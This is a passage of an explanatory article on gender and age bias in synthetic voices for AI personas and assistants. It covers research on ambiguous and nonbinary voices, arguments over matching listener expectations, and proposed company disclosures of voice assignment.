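Some personas imply an age, so the software shouldn't always choose age at random. For a retired engineer who gardens, it should use voices from the oldest age band and randomize only the gender. Otherwise it would sometimes give a retiree the voice of a 25-year-old.

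Step 4 can also bring the stereotype back. If a language model picks the "warmest" match for nurses and the most "authoritative" for engineers, the voices will be balanced by gender but still stereotyped in tone. The catalogue also limits the result, since several recent systems produce less varied female voices than male ones and rarely produce a recognisably elderly voice. If an age band is empty, the software should report it instead of substituting a younger voice.

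### Should a voice match what people expect?

Some designers think a voice should match what listeners expect. The review by De Cet and colleagues says that meeting expectations can make people accept a machine, and gives the example of researchers who chose a feminine voice for a kindergarten robot because most kindergarten staff are women. The argument is strongest when the contact is short and the stakes are high, as when someone hears health instructions over the phone and an unexpected voice could make them hesitate.

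The opposing view is that people's expectations come partly from the voices they already hear. If Mohsenin and Munz are right that unusual voices get low ratings because they are unfamiliar, a company that picks voices by their ratings will keep them unfamiliar and their ratings low. Whether to use unusual voices therefore depends on whether their ratings recover after months of use. It also depends on how much harm a stereotyped voice does outside the conversation, which is largely untested. A designer who thinks that harm is negligible has little reason to accept even a small loss in ratings.

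A third group objects to neutrality itself. Critics cited by Seymour and colleagues say that Q was meant to escape the male-female binary but presents trans and nonbinary voices as a single midpoint within it. In *Queer, Nonbinary, or Ambiguous?*, De Cet, Hope and Torre (2026) accept "ambiguous" for a voice meant to reduce gendering, but prefer terms such as "nonbinary" for one meant to represent people. They asked 18 nonbinary people to label four synthetic voices based on nonbinary speakers, and 39 of the 72 labels went beyond male and female. The most common were "nonbinary" and "any gender". The sample is small, and the survey didn't test whether people would object to "ambiguous".

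People who speak through a device have the clearest need for a wider range of voices. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, eight nonbinary users rated nearly every aspect of their synthetic voices about one point out of five lower than 45 women and men did. One of the nonbinary users chose a child's voice as the best available option, and another wanted a voice that confused people about the user's gender. A single neutral voice would not suit both of them, and an assistant's default voice would not help either.

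Replacing a female assistant with a neutral one may also remove a woman's voice without making the machine seem genderless, because listeners may imagine it as male. People who heard De Cet's ambiguous voice still tended to choose masculine parts for the robot. This is a reason to pair ambiguous voices with clearly female ones in expert roles.

### What companies could disclose

Gradium reports the share of female voices in its catalogue, ElevenLabs publishes the style prompts behind its personas, and Salesforce lists each voice's gender, but none of this shows which voices the software assigns to which jobs.

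A more useful disclosure would show which voices the software selects. For perhaps 30 jobs and a set of neutral personas, the company could publish the shares of female, male and ambiguous voices and how old the voices sound to listeners. It could also publish the default voice for each language, the order in which voices are listed, and the share of users who never change the default. Buyers could then compare the results with their own baseline.

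Studies of gender-ambiguous voices need a common way to measure ambiguity. Tolmeijer's team let listeners answer "female", "male" or "unsure", and called a voice ambiguous on a split of 58% male to 42% female. Other researchers offered the answers "both" and "neither". The review by De Cet and colleagues proposes a five-point scale from masculine to feminine, with "ambiguous" in the middle. The scale still needs validation, and it can't distinguish listeners who hear both genders from those who hear neither.
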